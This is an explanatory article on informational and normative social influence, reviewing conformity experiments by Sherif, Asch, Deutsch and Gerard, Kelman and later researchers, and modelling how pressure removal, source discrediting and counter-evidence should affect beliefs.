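# Informational and normative social influence, and why internalised conformity resists correction

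## What are informational and normative influence?

Informational and normative social influence are the two main reasons psychologists give for conformity, the tendency of people to bring what they say or believe into line with others. Suppose a woman in her first week at a new job sits in a meeting where her colleagues agree that a project will take six weeks. She had privately guessed ten, but she says six. The influence is informational if she says it because her colleagues know the work and she takes their agreement as a sign that her own guess was wrong. It is normative if she says it because she wants them to like her and contradicting everyone would be a poor start. In a similar example in *The Many Varieties of Conformity*, a chapter of an open social psychology textbook, a newcomer to a job copies colleagues for both reasons at once.

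The standard definitions come from Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), which defines normative influence as "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another" and informational influence as an influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". They call an expectation positive if meeting it leads to good feeling and solidarity and failing to meet it leads to alienation. "Another" can be a single person, a group or even oneself, since people hold expectations of their own conduct and feel anxious or guilty when they fall short.

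Deutsch and Gerard remarked that the two influences commonly occur together, but either can occur alone. People can say something they don't believe because those around them believe it. They can also accept an opponent's belief as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent. In the paper's clearest example of purely informational influence, someone judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion, then learns that a "measuring or computing machine" with a perfect record gives the other answer. The person may well change their mind, even though there is nobody to please.

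### Sherif's moving light and Asch's lines

Much of the later research relies on two experimental set-ups, one with no clear answer and one with an obvious answer.

In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, Sherif (1935) studied how people make judgements without an outside standard. He used the autokinetic effect, in which a small, stationary point of light in a completely dark room seems to move because the viewer has nothing to locate it against. Sherif seated male students five metres from such a light, told them it would move, and asked them to estimate the distance in inches, a hundred times per session. Nineteen men did this alone. Each settled on his own range, and the ranges differed widely. One man's median estimate was just over a third of an inch, and another's was more than nine and a half inches. Sherif then ran forty men in groups of two or three, who called out their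 estimates in any order they liked. In half the groups, each man first had a session alone. In one of these groups, the men's medians were as much as 6.84 inches apart at first, but within a fifth of an inch of one another by their third session together. The other groups began together, converged at once, and largely kept to the common figure when each man later judged alone. Only about a quarter of the participants said that the others had influenced them.

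Nobody in these groups followed a script, and another man's estimate was almost the only evidence each man had. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a task with a clear answer, on which people working alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. Seven to nine students looked at one card with a single line and another with three, and each in turn said aloud which of the three matched the single line. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the students were confederates, accomplices who posed as participants and gave scripted answers. The one real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others before he spoke. On 12 of the 18 trials, the critical trials, the confederates all named the same wrong line. On the rest they answered correctly so that he wouldn't suspect a plot.

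The 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8 per cent of critical trials. About a quarter of the men never yielded, and some yielded nearly every time. Asch also widened the difference between the lines, hoping to find a point where everyone would trust his own eyes, but some still went along with the group when the difference was seven inches.

Deutsch and Gerard thought Asch's task involved both informational and normative influence, so it may be too simple to call Sherif's task informational and Asch's normative. The participant in Asch's task knows that the question has one right answer, and that the others are looking at the same lines, trying to be correct, and all agree. If he couldn't see the lines himself, he might safely stake his life on their answer. He hesitates only because he also trusts his own eyes, and he sees a different answer. The normative influence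 comes from sitting among acquaintances who may ridicule him. *The Many Varieties of Conformity* presents Asch's result as evidence of normative influence because the men were giving plainly wrong answers out loud.

Asch's interviews with participants support this reading. Some of those who yielded most had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", while others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. A more troubled group took the disagreement as a sign of some general defect in themselves and tried desperately to hide it. Both influences affected this group, who took the majority's answers as evidence about themselves and also feared what the majority would think.

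### Kelman's three outcomes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman was interested in how deep a change in opinion goes and how long it lasts. He began with the usual contrast between public conformity and private acceptance, but abandoned it after reading accounts of "thought reform" in Chinese prisons. The prisoners had come to believe what their captors told them, so their conformity was more than public. Yet their new beliefs remained separate from the rest of their values and needed constant outside support. Kelman therefore distinguished three processes in *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961).

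In compliance, people go along with others to gain a favourable reaction or avoid a bad one, but keep their own view. Kelman's example is someone who voices only "correct" opinions to avoid losing a government job. In identification, people come to believe a view because it belongs to a relationship or role through which they define themselves, as when children take over their parents' attitudes. In internalisation, people accept a view because its content fits their values or helps them solve a problem, as when someone takes an expert's advice and adapts it to their own circumstances. The fit need not be rational. Kelman also counted the authoritarian who takes up racist attitudes because they suit a paranoid picture of the world. He warned that the three rarely occur in pure form.

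Each process has its own conditions for lasting:

| Outcome | What gives the source its power | When the opinion shows | When the person gives it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Control over rewards and punishments | When the source can observe the person | When it no longer brings social rewards |
| Identification | Attractiveness as a model or partner | When the relationship or role is in play | When it no longer sustains a satisfying relationship |
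| Internalisation | Credibility, meaning expertise and trustworthiness | When the issue touches the person's values | When it no longer seems the best way to serve those values |

Internalised conformity in the broad sense, which psychologists also call private acceptance, means that a person has come to hold another's view as their own. This includes identification. Kelman's "internalisation" is narrower, because it also requires the view to fit with the person's other values.

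Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, described the original test of this scheme, an experiment he had published in 1958. Black college freshmen each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker seemed to control things the students needed, to be attractive, to be credible, or, in the control version, to be low on all three. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. The speaker could learn their answers to one. He could not learn their answers to another, but the situation kept him in their minds. Neither condition held for the third. Students who heard the controlling speaker changed their opinions only where he could learn their answers. The change depended on the speaker being in their minds if he was the attractive one, and on neither condition if he was the credible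 one.

The results match the predictions, but they come from one recorded message on one issue. Kelman also reported a 1960 experiment with a different message and manipulation. Participants heard a recording in favour of a new science education programme. One version linked the programme to groups the listeners admired, and its opponents to groups they disliked. Another explained how the programme would serve the value of personal responsibility. Opinions in the second group depended less on whether listeners were thinking of the speaker. They were also more complex and carried over more readily to other issues.

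### Motive and outcome

"Informational" and "normative" describe why a person conforms, while "compliance" and "private acceptance" describe what changes as a result. Kelman noted in 1961 that some researchers had classified influence by its effects and others by its reasons. His three processes each link a motive to an outcome, but he treated that link as a hypothesis. His 1958 experiment tested it by varying the source of the speaker's power and checking whether the predicted kind of change followed.

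According to *The Many Varieties of Conformity*, informational influence normally ends in private acceptance and normative influence often ends in public compliance. These are empirical claims rather than definitions, so experiments could count against them, and there are exceptions. The same chapter mentions people who start smoking to please their friends, a normative motive, and soon convince themselves that smoking is acceptable. Informational influence can also fail to change a belief, since people may accept another's word as evidence and still find their own evidence stronger. Some of the men who held out against Asch's majority did so after a period of real doubt.

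Other men in that experiment came to believe that the majority was right, but kept dissenting because they felt obliged to report what they saw. An observer who counted only spoken answers would wrongly class them as uninfluenced. Asch had raised the opposite problem with earlier studies, in which students moved their stated preferences towards those of experts or large groups. He suspected that some of the students had changed only their answers, and were saying what they thought good subjects should say.

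An early study by Kelman found that stronger pressure to agree produced more outward agreement but less private attitude change. In Kelman's account, seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their existing views, then wrote essays giving their own. Some were strongly encouraged to side with the speaker and promised an attractive reward, while others had much more freedom. The pupils under pressure agreed with the speaker most in their essays. But questionnaires before and after the talk showed that the pupils with more freedom changed their attitudes more, even those whose essays had disagreed with the speaker.

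### Three meanings of correction

The claim that internalised conformity resists correction is hard to assess without defining "correction". Researchers have tested correction in three different ways.

Pressure removal tests whether the change survives when nobody is watching or the group has gone. The newcomer's manager might, for instance, collect anonymous estimates after the meeting. Source discrediting tests whether the change survives news that the source was random, biased or fake. The newcomer might learn, for example, that her colleagues had confused the project with a smaller one. Counter-evidence tests whether the change survives direct evidence that the adopted judgement is wrong, such as records of similar projects that all took nine weeks or more.

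If she said six only to fit in, she will write ten on the anonymous form. Yet learning that her colleagues were mistaken may not change her public answer, because they still expect her to agree. Similarly, Asch found that many of the men who went along in the line experiment did so even though they suspected that the others were "sheep" following the first speaker, or victims of an optical illusion.

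If she came to believe the estimate, she will write six on the form. There is nothing wrong with that, since any honest change of mind would hold in private too. If her belief still rests only on her colleagues' word when she hears of the mistake, she has reason to drop it. If she has since thought of her own reasons, such as that the design is already finished, those remain, and whether she should keep the belief depends on how good they are. The project records are evidence about the estimate itself, whoever supplied it, so they may overturn a belief that persisted after its source was discredited. Conversely, someone with great faith in a source may explain away contrary records but then abandon the belief on learning that the source was a fake.

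The solo sessions in Sherif's experiment and the questionnaires in Kelman's tested what happened when social pressure was removed. Sherif took care to keep participants from seeing evidence that the light's movement was an illusion. He dropped a question about its direction from the group sessions, because participants who noticed that they had seen different directions would have realised this. One man held a finger between his eye and the light, saw that the light did not cross it, and asked the experimenter whether it was really moving. The experimenter only asked why he wanted to know, and before the next session told the group to keep still. All three men in that group had most often answered zero in the first session, but their most common answer in the second was four inches.

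Kelman's theory implies that internalised opinions outlast surveillance, but not that they withstand every kind of correction. Kelman wrote that these opinions become independent of their source gradually, so discrediting the source may still work while an opinion is new. He also expected people to abandon internalised opinions once they saw that the opinions no longer served their values. He described such opinions as flexible because they and the person's other beliefs affect each other. On his account, the rigid opinions are those that people adopt through identification, which in extreme cases stay isolated from everything else the person believes.

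## How did experiments tell the two apart, and are they really separate?

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard tested whether people conform less when nobody can tell which answer was theirs. Anonymity should reduce conformity if people conform because of what others will think of them, but it should make no difference if they take the others' answers as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard also gave people a stronger tie to the group to see whether its influence grew. The participants were 101 psychology students at New York University who thought they were taking part in a study of perception.

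### Deutsch and Gerard's experiment

The task was Asch's, but with only three confederates, all strangers to the participant. Each student went through the 18 line comparisons twice. In one series the lines stayed in view while everyone answered. In the other, the experimenters took the lines away and called for the first answer about three seconds later, so the students had to rely on memory. About half the students began with each series. The majority was wrong on 12 trials in each series, so a student could make up to 24 errors by following it.

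In the face-to-face condition, the student sat with the confederates and everyone spoke aloud. In the anonymous condition, four real students sat behind partitions, with no confederates in the room, and answered by pressing one of three buttons. Each had a panel of lights that seemed to show what the other three had chosen. Each of the four was told they were Subject No. 3, and a hidden accomplice worked the lights for Nos. 1, 2 and 4.

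The group condition used the same booths and buttons, but the experimenters told the students that their group was competing against nineteen others. Each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of tickets to a Broadway play, and any member's wrong answer would count against the group.

In some versions, the students also wrote their own answer on each trial before learning what the others had chosen. The table gives the average number of errors in the majority's direction.

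| Condition | Lines visible (of 12) | Lines remembered (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, rewarded as a group | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, answer first written on an erasable pad | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, answer first written on an unsigned sheet | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, answer first written on a signed sheet | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.38 |

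Students who answered face to face followed the majority on about 30 per cent of critical trials, and anonymous students on about 25 per cent. Deutsch and Gerard found the difference statistically significant, but it is small, and most of it came from trials in which students judged the lines from memory. When the lines were in view, as they were in Asch's experiment, anonymity reduced errors by only about a quarter of an error per student over twelve trials.

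The promise of theatre tickets had a much larger effect. Rewarded students made more than twice as many errors as other anonymous students. Seven of the fifteen rewarded students mentioned, without being asked, that they felt an obligation to the group, and nobody in the unrewarded condition did. Deutsch and Gerard took this as strong evidence of normative influence.

That reading is odd because only correct answers helped the group. A student who saw the right line but named the wrong one out of loyalty made the group less likely to win the tickets. Some may have felt that a good member should agree with the group, whatever the rules. But the prize also gave the other members a reason to look carefully, which would make their agreement better evidence of the right answer. Deutsch and Gerard argued that students who had never worked together had no reason to trust one another more in one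 condition than in the other, since everyone in both was trying to be right. They did not test this assumption.

Students also made more errors when they had to remember the lines. Those who began with the remembered lines averaged 5.71 errors over the whole experiment, against 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggested that people who give way once when unsure give way more easily afterwards.

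### Writing the answer down first

Deutsch and Gerard thought that normative influence could also protect a person's judgement, because people expect themselves to stand by what they think, and others may expect it of them too. To strengthen these expectations, the experimenters had some students commit to an answer in writing. Some signed their sheets, knowing they would hand them to the experimenter. Others left theirs unsigned and threw them away after the first series. A third set wrote on a Magic Pad, which clears when the user lifts its plastic cover, and erased each answer at the end of the trial.

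All three methods reduced errors, but the sheets worked much better than the pad, even though the unsigned sheet was meant to be just as private. Deutsch and Gerard's "hunch" was that students who wrote in ink felt that somebody might read their answers. On this view, students who used the pad had only their own expectations to live up to, while those who used either sheet also had other people's.

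The explanation came after the results, and one of the study's other figures does not fit it. If outside expectations strengthen a commitment, students who signed their sheets should have made fewer errors than those who didn't. Among students who answered face to face, those who signed made more errors, 2.52 against 1.67.

A written answer is also a record of what the student saw. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledged that the pad kept students from misremembering their first judgement after learning the others' answers. This benefit is informational, because it gives the student better evidence to weigh against the majority's. It would matter most when the lines were no longer visible, and the difference between visible and remembered lines did shrink or disappear when students wrote their answers down. The experiment therefore shows that a prior answer protects people, which makes it a possible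 remedy for unwanted influence, but it does not show how much of the protection is normative.

### What remains when nobody can see

Students in the booths still made far more errors than people who judge the lines alone. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that these students had used the others' answers as information, even with most of the social pressure removed.

That conclusion depends on the students having felt anonymous. The experimenters never told them outright that nobody could identify their answers. They assumed the students would work this out, but questionnaires after the experiment showed that many had not. For those students, the partitions hid only the others' visible reactions, such as raised eyebrows and looks of amazement. Some of the 5.92 errors were therefore probably normative, and Deutsch and Gerard thought that clearer anonymity would have lowered the figure.

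The comparison with people judging alone is also weak, because Deutsch and Gerard didn't test such a group themselves. They used Asch's, whose members averaged well under one error each but were different people using different equipment. Asch's group also judged the lines while they were in view, so Deutsch and Gerard had no baseline for lines judged from memory, where some errors may have been ordinary forgetting.

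Even perfect anonymity would not remove all normative influence as Deutsch and Gerard defined it, because their definition includes people's expectations of themselves. Someone who hates being the odd one out may feel uncomfortable about it even in a closed booth. The students also knew that an experimenter was running the session and wanted their answers.

Other researchers found larger differences between public and private answers. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) report in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* that conformity in one of Asch's experiments fell from 43 per cent in public to 12.5 per cent in private. They also report a fall from 58 to 33 per cent for *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990). In both cases, people who answered privately still made many more errors than the roughly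 1 per cent that people make alone. Something besides the fear of being seen must have influenced them, but these figures don't give an agreed estimate of how much.

The figures for private conformity may also be too low. In these experiments, the confederates usually answer aloud while only the participant answers privately. Abrams and colleagues argued that this difference could make participants feel like outsiders and shift their answers away from the group's, which would hide some of its informational influence.

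Sowden and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid the problem. They told 21 women at King's College London that the study was about how preparing to speak or type affects perception. Each woman sat with three confederates, looked at a grey square on a large screen, and gave its shade as a number from 1 to 99. The confederates answered first. On some trials everyone spoke, on some everyone typed, and on others one person typed while the rest spoke. All four took turns being the only one to type, so answering privately did not single out the participant.

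When the confederates gave answers about 15 points off the true shade, participants who typed their answers moved towards the confederates' by 1.53 points on average, compared with trials on which the confederates were right. Participants who spoke their answers moved by 4.33 points. Sowden and colleagues attributed the 1.53 points to informational influence and the extra 2.80 to normative influence. The difference between these two amounts was not statistically significant, so they could not show that either influence was larger.

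This design improves on Deutsch and Gerard's because it compares each person with herself and measures small shifts that a choice between three lines would miss. But the sample was small and included only young women, and the labels still depend on the assumption that privacy removes normative influence and changes nothing else. If speaking in front of others also makes people less sure of what they saw, some of the extra 2.80 points is informational influence.

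### What Asch's participants said

Asch's interviews, described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), suggest that having to answer aloud made participants more afraid that their eyesight or judgement was defective, because the others would find out.

Asch thought the strongest reason for yielding was that participants could not bear to look different when it might lead others to disapprove of them or suspect them of a defect. One man, who followed the majority on ten of the twelve critical trials, said he had agreed "less because they were right than because I wanted to agree with them". Another, who followed it on six, at first thought something was wrong with him and wanted to hide it. Later he felt that the group was wrong, but he went along because he wasn't certain he was right. A third man, who made eight errors, accepted the majority's view enough to try to "shrink the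 line mentally".

The confederates had done little to provoke these fears. Asch had told them to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the participant, look directly at him or pretend to be surprised by his answers.

When Asch asked the men whether the others had made them doubt their accuracy, 70 per cent of the 54 who answered said yes. Of the 47 asked about their eyesight, 40 per cent had doubted it. Asch also asked whether a ruler would have proved them right on the trials where they had disagreed with the group. Among those who never yielded, 87 per cent thought it would, compared with 41 per cent of those who had yielded on eight to eleven trials.

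This pattern fits both informational and normative influence. The men who yielded most were also the least sure of what they saw, which suggests informational influence. But Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that uncertainty makes people more open to both kinds, because someone who is unsure of an answer is less committed to defending it. The men may also have started to doubt what they saw only after yielding, as a way of making sense of having yielded.

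A more basic problem with relying on the interviews is that people who misreport how often they conformed may also misreport why. Asch asked 58 of the men how often they had gone against their own first choice, and nearly all those who had yielded gave too low a figure. Their estimates were four errors too low on average, and some men who had yielded ten times or more remembered doing it once or twice. Men asked how often they had disagreed with the group were wrong by less than one trial on average. Asch suspected that most of the underestimation came from reluctance to admit yielding.

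During the interviews, Asch showed some of the men the comparisons they had got wrong. They now judged every one correctly, and several were astonished at the answers they had given a quarter of an hour earlier. A very few insisted that they had always named the line that looked equal to them. By then the group had gone, the men knew its answers had been scripted, and the lines were in front of them. These three corrections came together, so it is impossible to tell which one worked.

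Asch's colleague Dorothy Dinnerstein suggested a neater way to separate the motives, which was to ask participants how the lines looked to them instead of which lines were equal. The majority can't know this better than the participant does, so participants who still gave the majority's answer would be showing an unwillingness to differ.

### When accuracy matters more

Experimenters can also separate the motives by making mistakes matter more. Someone who goes along to avoid standing out should then do so less, while someone who is looking for the right answer and doesn't trust their own should, if anything, rely on other people more.

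Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that an incentive for accuracy reduced conformity on an easy task and increased it on a difficult one. According to Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, 90 participants in one of the 1996 studies did eyewitness tasks, such as picking a man out of a line-up, alongside two confederates who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 by finishing in the top 12 per cent for accuracy, and the rest were offered no reward. On the easy version, participants without the incentive conformed about as often as Asch's had, and the incentive cut the rate by about half, to 15 per cent. On the difficult version, the incentive increased conformity, and Baron and colleagues found the same increase in a second study.

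This reversal is hard to explain if people conform for only one reason. If the participants cared only about being right, and the incentive made them weigh the evidence more carefully, that would explain the results on the difficult task, where two agreeing witnesses might well be more reliable than one's own glimpse. It would not explain why participants with no prize at stake went wrong so often on the easy task. People who do Asch's task alone have no prize either, and they hardly ever make a mistake. The participants must have had some motive for agreeing that competed with accuracy, and the money weakened it.

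Franzen and Mader pointed out that the samples were small and described the wider evidence on incentives as inconclusive. In one online experiment, 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each, and paying them for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often. In another, based on the line task, conformity disappeared when participants were paid individually, although only ten people were in that condition. These results conflict less than they seem to. The trivia setting was largely informational, because the questions are hard for anyone who doesn't know the answer and nobody else was in the room, whereas the line task is easy. In both experiments, payment changed conformity in the direction we would expect from Baron and colleagues' results.

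Franzen and Mader replicated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and included 202 of them in the analysis. Each participant judged ten sets of lines in a group with five confederates, who gave the wrong answer on six sets, the critical trials. Half the participants received a fixed fee, and the others could also earn one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Those on the fixed fee followed the majority on 33 per cent of critical trials, close to Asch's 36.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those paid for accuracy. A franc is a small sum, so the result doesn't show how much conformity a larger reward would remove.

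After judging the lines, the same groups answered five yes-or-no political questions aloud. The confederates' answers shifted the participants' by 38 percentage points on average. For example, 72 per cent of participants said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, and 29 per cent did when the confederates said the opposite. Many participants had probably never thought much about the questions, so they may have taken the others' confidence as a reason to believe them. Or they may have wanted to avoid an argument with strangers. Franzen and Mader did not ask them again in private, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

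Franzen and Mader tested whether people who want approval conform more, as we would expect if the errors on the line task were mainly normative. Across the whole sample, scores on a questionnaire about the need for social approval did not predict how often people followed the majority. There was a small relationship among women and none among men. This is some evidence against the idea that people conformed simply because they wanted to be liked. But a person can fear looking foolish during a short experiment without generally craving approval, and Franzen and Mader acknowledged that their personality measures may have been too crude.

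### The wider record

Asch's basic finding also holds for people other than his students. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined the results of 133 experiments that used his line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer on 29 per cent of critical trials, with a range from 0 to 60 per cent. The average was 25 per cent in experiments that used exactly Asch's lines and had confederates in the room. Conformity in the United States had fallen since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries whose people put more weight on the group than on the individual. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a rate of 35.4 per cent for a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina by Ušto and colleagues.

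Bond and Smith also looked for differences between experiments that might explain why people conform. They expected less conformity when the majority would not learn the participant's answer, as the normative account predicts, but they found no significant difference.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Only 14 of the 133 experiments hid participants' answers from the majority, and those 14 differed from the rest in many other ways. Bond and Smith's statistical model also left much of the variation between experiments unexplained. Comparisons of public and private answers within a single experiment deserve more weight, because the task and the kind of participant are the same. In those comparisons, researchers have found more conformity in public.

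Knowing the majority personally made surprisingly little difference to conformity. At one of Asch's three colleges, the majority often included people the participant knew and would have to face again. If participants yielded from fear of disapproval, these students should have yielded most, but they had the lowest error rate, at 33.4 per cent. The differences between the colleges were not statistically significant. This puzzled Asch, because his observations had convinced him that these students were in the strongest conflict. Their college also took particular care to teach independence, which may have balanced the pressure. Bond and Smith likewise found little difference between American experiments with friends or acquaintances and those with strangers. They suspected that participants saw even strangers as fellow students, and so as members of their own group.

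### One process or two?

The main objection to Deutsch and Gerard's distinction is based on this idea of one's own group. The psychologist John Turner and his colleagues developed self-categorisation theory in the 1980s. According to the theory, people think of themselves as members of social categories, such as students or engineers, and which category matters depends on the situation. They expect others in the same category to see the same thing in the same way. If those others disagree, they become uncertain and look for a way to restore agreement, but they can attribute disagreement from outsiders to the outsiders being different.

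If this is right, people treat another person's judgement as evidence only when they see that person as "one of us". The view the group shares is also the view its members are supposed to hold, and they take it to be true. They therefore don't consult the group for information and then separately worry about what it expects. On this view, the newcomer in the meeting both believes her colleagues' estimate and wants to agree with them because she now counts herself as one of the team.

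Hogg and Reid (2006), in *Social Identity Self Categorization Communication of Group Norms*, focus on how individuals represent norms in their own minds. A person can follow a norm of this kind when alone, and will experience it as a belief about the world.

Turner's theory explains the most striking result in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment well. The rewarded students had the same booths, partitions and buttons as the other anonymous students, so they were no easier to watch. But they had a reason to think of their group of four as a team, and they made twice as many errors. The theory would predict this if the students came to see the others' answers as their own group's, and therefore as more likely to be right.

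Deutsch and Gerard had partly foreseen the objection. In a footnote, they agreed that group members normally trust one another's judgements more than a stranger's. In their view, this is because members usually know from experience that the others are reliable and mean well, so a group with no history gives its members no extra reason for trust. Turner disagreed, arguing that people only have to see the others as belonging to their own category to trust them more.

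Several findings show that group membership matters. Bond and Smith cite Abrams and colleagues, among others, who found that participants conformed more to a majority from their own group. In Bond and Smith's own analysis of American experiments, participants conformed less to outsiders, but this difference was no longer significant when they analysed all countries together. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists the Bosnian replication as another case in which participants followed their own group more.

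However, both theories predict these results, so the results don't show which is right. On Deutsch and Gerard's account, people care less about outsiders' approval and may also have less reason to trust what outsiders say. Either difference, or both, could explain why people conform less to outsiders.

Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, made a more distinctive prediction about group polarisation, the tendency of groups to settle on a more extreme position than their members' average starting point. They argued that people conform to a norm that sets their own group apart from others, so the norm depends on which other group they have in mind. The same people should become more cautious if they compare themselves with a group of risk-takers. If members were only pooling what they knew about the question, comparing themselves with another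 group would give them no new evidence about it and no obvious reason to change their position.

Researchers who keep the distinction can point to the difference between public and private answers. If people follow their group only because they think it is right, they should give the same answer whether or not the group can hear them. Yet even in Abrams and colleagues' own experiment, participants conformed much more in public. Abrams and colleagues could reply that answering privately made participants feel less like members of the group, so privacy changed the group's value as evidence as well as the risk of disapproval.

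Sowden and colleagues had everyone take turns at typing because of this reply. The participants still conformed more when they spoke. A woman typing her answer while the others spoke may still have felt slightly apart from them for those few seconds. But she wasn't the outsider throughout, and the difference was large, since participants' answers moved almost three times as much in public as in private.

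Baron and colleagues' reversal is also hard for a single-process theory to explain. The majority was of the same kind on the easy and difficult tasks, so the confederates' group membership cannot by itself explain why a prize for accuracy reduced conformity on the easy task and increased it on the difficult one. Turner's theory could perhaps account for this if what people see for themselves sometimes outweighs the group's answer. It would still have to explain why people who could see the answer clearly followed the group when there was no prize.

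The distinction also applies where only one influence is present, as when people learn from an opponent or hide their views from an enemy to escape punishment. They do not share a group with the other person in either case.

Some researchers have hoped that brain scans would show directly whether conformity involves more than compliance. Stallen and Sanfey (2015), in *The neuroscience of social conformity*, describe an experiment in which participants judged rotated shapes after seeing other people's wrong answers. When participants conformed, activity changed in areas involved in seeing and mentally rotating the shapes, and the experimenters found no activity in frontal areas linked to decisions. The experimenters concluded that the other people's answers had altered what participants perceived, not just what they chose to say. In other experiments, learning that other people liked a face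 or a song changed activity in areas that track how much a person values something.

These findings suggest that some conformity is more than outward agreement, but they provide little evidence about the motive for it. Stallen and Sanfey warn against inferring a mental process from which brain area is active, because each area is involved in several processes. For instance, when people learn that they disagree with a group, activity rises in a region of the medial frontal cortex, and the size of the response predicts whether they will change their answer. Stallen and Sanfey think the response could reflect a reappraisal of the evidence or the unpleasantness of disagreeing with the group.

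Overall, the evidence favours two motives, which group membership can strengthen at the same time. Turner's objection works best against classifying whole situations as informational or normative, since friends can also provide facts and experts can also exert pressure. It also affects how long we should expect a change to last. If someone accepts a judgement as true because it is "ours", answering privately need not weaken their belief, but leaving the group might. Kelman expected the same of opinions that people adopt through identification.

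## How does each kind of influence work on a belief?

Simple mathematical models of informational and normative influence show what each of the three kinds of correction should do. *Social learning across adolescence*, a paper on how the brain handles social information, links informational influence to how accurate an option seems and normative influence to its social value. Only informational influence therefore needs to affect what a person believes is true.

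### Informational influence as evidence

Someone who treats another person's judgement as evidence has to combine it with what she already thought. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct way to do this, and the sum is easiest in log-odds. If the answer must be either A or B, a person who is 70 per cent sure of A has odds of 70 to 30 on A. Her log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(0.7/0.3), which is 0.85. Log-odds are zero when the two answers seem equally likely, positive when A seems likelier, and negative when B does. Each judgement she hears adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how reliable its source is:

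ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(p / (1 − p)) + s₁ ln(r₁ / (1 − r₁)) + s₂ ln(r₂ / (1 − r₂)) + …

Here p is her confidence in A before she hears from anyone, and q is her confidence afterwards. For each numbered source, r is the probability that it is right, and s is +1 if it says A and −1 if it says B. The equation assumes that the sources judged independently and that each is equally reliable whichever answer is true.

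Suppose she is 70 per cent confident in A, and three independent people, each right 70 per cent of the time, all say B. Each judgement lowers her log-odds by 0.85, so the three together take them from 0.85 to −1.69, and her confidence in A falls to 15.5 per cent. If the three had all copied one person, only one judgement would count. Her log-odds would fall to zero and her confidence to 50 per cent.

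A source that is right half the time has no effect, because ln(0.5/0.5) is zero. If a source is usually wrong, its claims are evidence for the opposite. Oktar and Lombrozo's *How aggregated opinions shape beliefs* gives the example of someone who believes in climate change and reads that 87 per cent of a group deny it. If she knows the group is usually wrong, learning from it would make her more confident that climate change is real, while conforming to it would move her towards denial.

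### Normative influence as a cost

Now suppose that the others' answers give her no information about the question, but she dislikes contradicting them. She gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses c points for disagreeing, where c stands for the embarrassment or disapproval she expects. Saying A earns her 0.7 − c points on average, and saying B earns her 0.3. She therefore says B whenever c is greater than 0.4, although she still thinks A is 70 per cent likely to be correct.

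If a person's confidence p is above one half, the penalty that makes her give way is 2p − 1. It is 0.98 for someone who is 99 per cent sure and only 0.1 for someone who is 55 per cent sure. This is another reason to expect, as Deutsch and Gerard predicted, that unsure people yield more easily to social pressure as well as to evidence.

A bigger prize for accuracy also raises the threshold. If a correct answer earns 2 points, she gives way only when c exceeds 0.8. This fits Baron and colleagues' easy task, where an incentive reduced conformity, but not their difficult one, where an incentive increased it. Someone who already thinks the others are probably right will agree with them whatever the prize, unless something holds her back. For example, she may be reluctant to abandon her own answer, and a prize could overcome that reluctance.

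*(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) describes a model by Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner in which both kinds of influence act on a group at once. In each round, members average their own earlier beliefs with what the others have said, then choose what to say, partly to fit in with the group. A statement that one member makes to fit in can therefore change what another member believes.

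This should make the evidence weaker. Suppose each of the three people in the illustration had a 50 per cent chance of saying B under pressure, whatever they thought, and otherwise gave an honest judgement. If a listener knew this, their confidence would fall only from 70 to 51 per cent. Together, the three answers would count for about as much as one sincere answer.

### What each correction should do

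The table shows the three kinds of correction applied to two people, one who says B purely because of the evidence and one who says B purely because of the pressure. The penalty for dissent is 0 points for the first person and 0.5 points for the second.

| Situation | Informational influence only | Normative influence only |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | Believes A at 15.5 per cent, says B | Believes A at 70 per cent, says B |
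| Pressure removal: nobody will see the answer | No change | Same belief, says A |
| Source discrediting: the three were guessing at random | Belief returns to 70 per cent, says A | No change, if the three still expect agreement |
| Counter-evidence: a test that is right 95 per cent of the time favours A | Belief rises to 78 per cent, says A | Belief rises to 98 per cent, says A |

Privacy doesn't change the belief of someone who was persuaded, because no term in her equation depends on who is watching. If she learns that the three were guessing, their reliability drops from 70 to 50 per cent, so their terms become zero and she returns to her original belief. If she learns instead that they copied one person, she should be 50 per cent sure of A. If she learns that they were wrong 70 per cent of the time, she should be 97 per cent sure of A, well above where she began.

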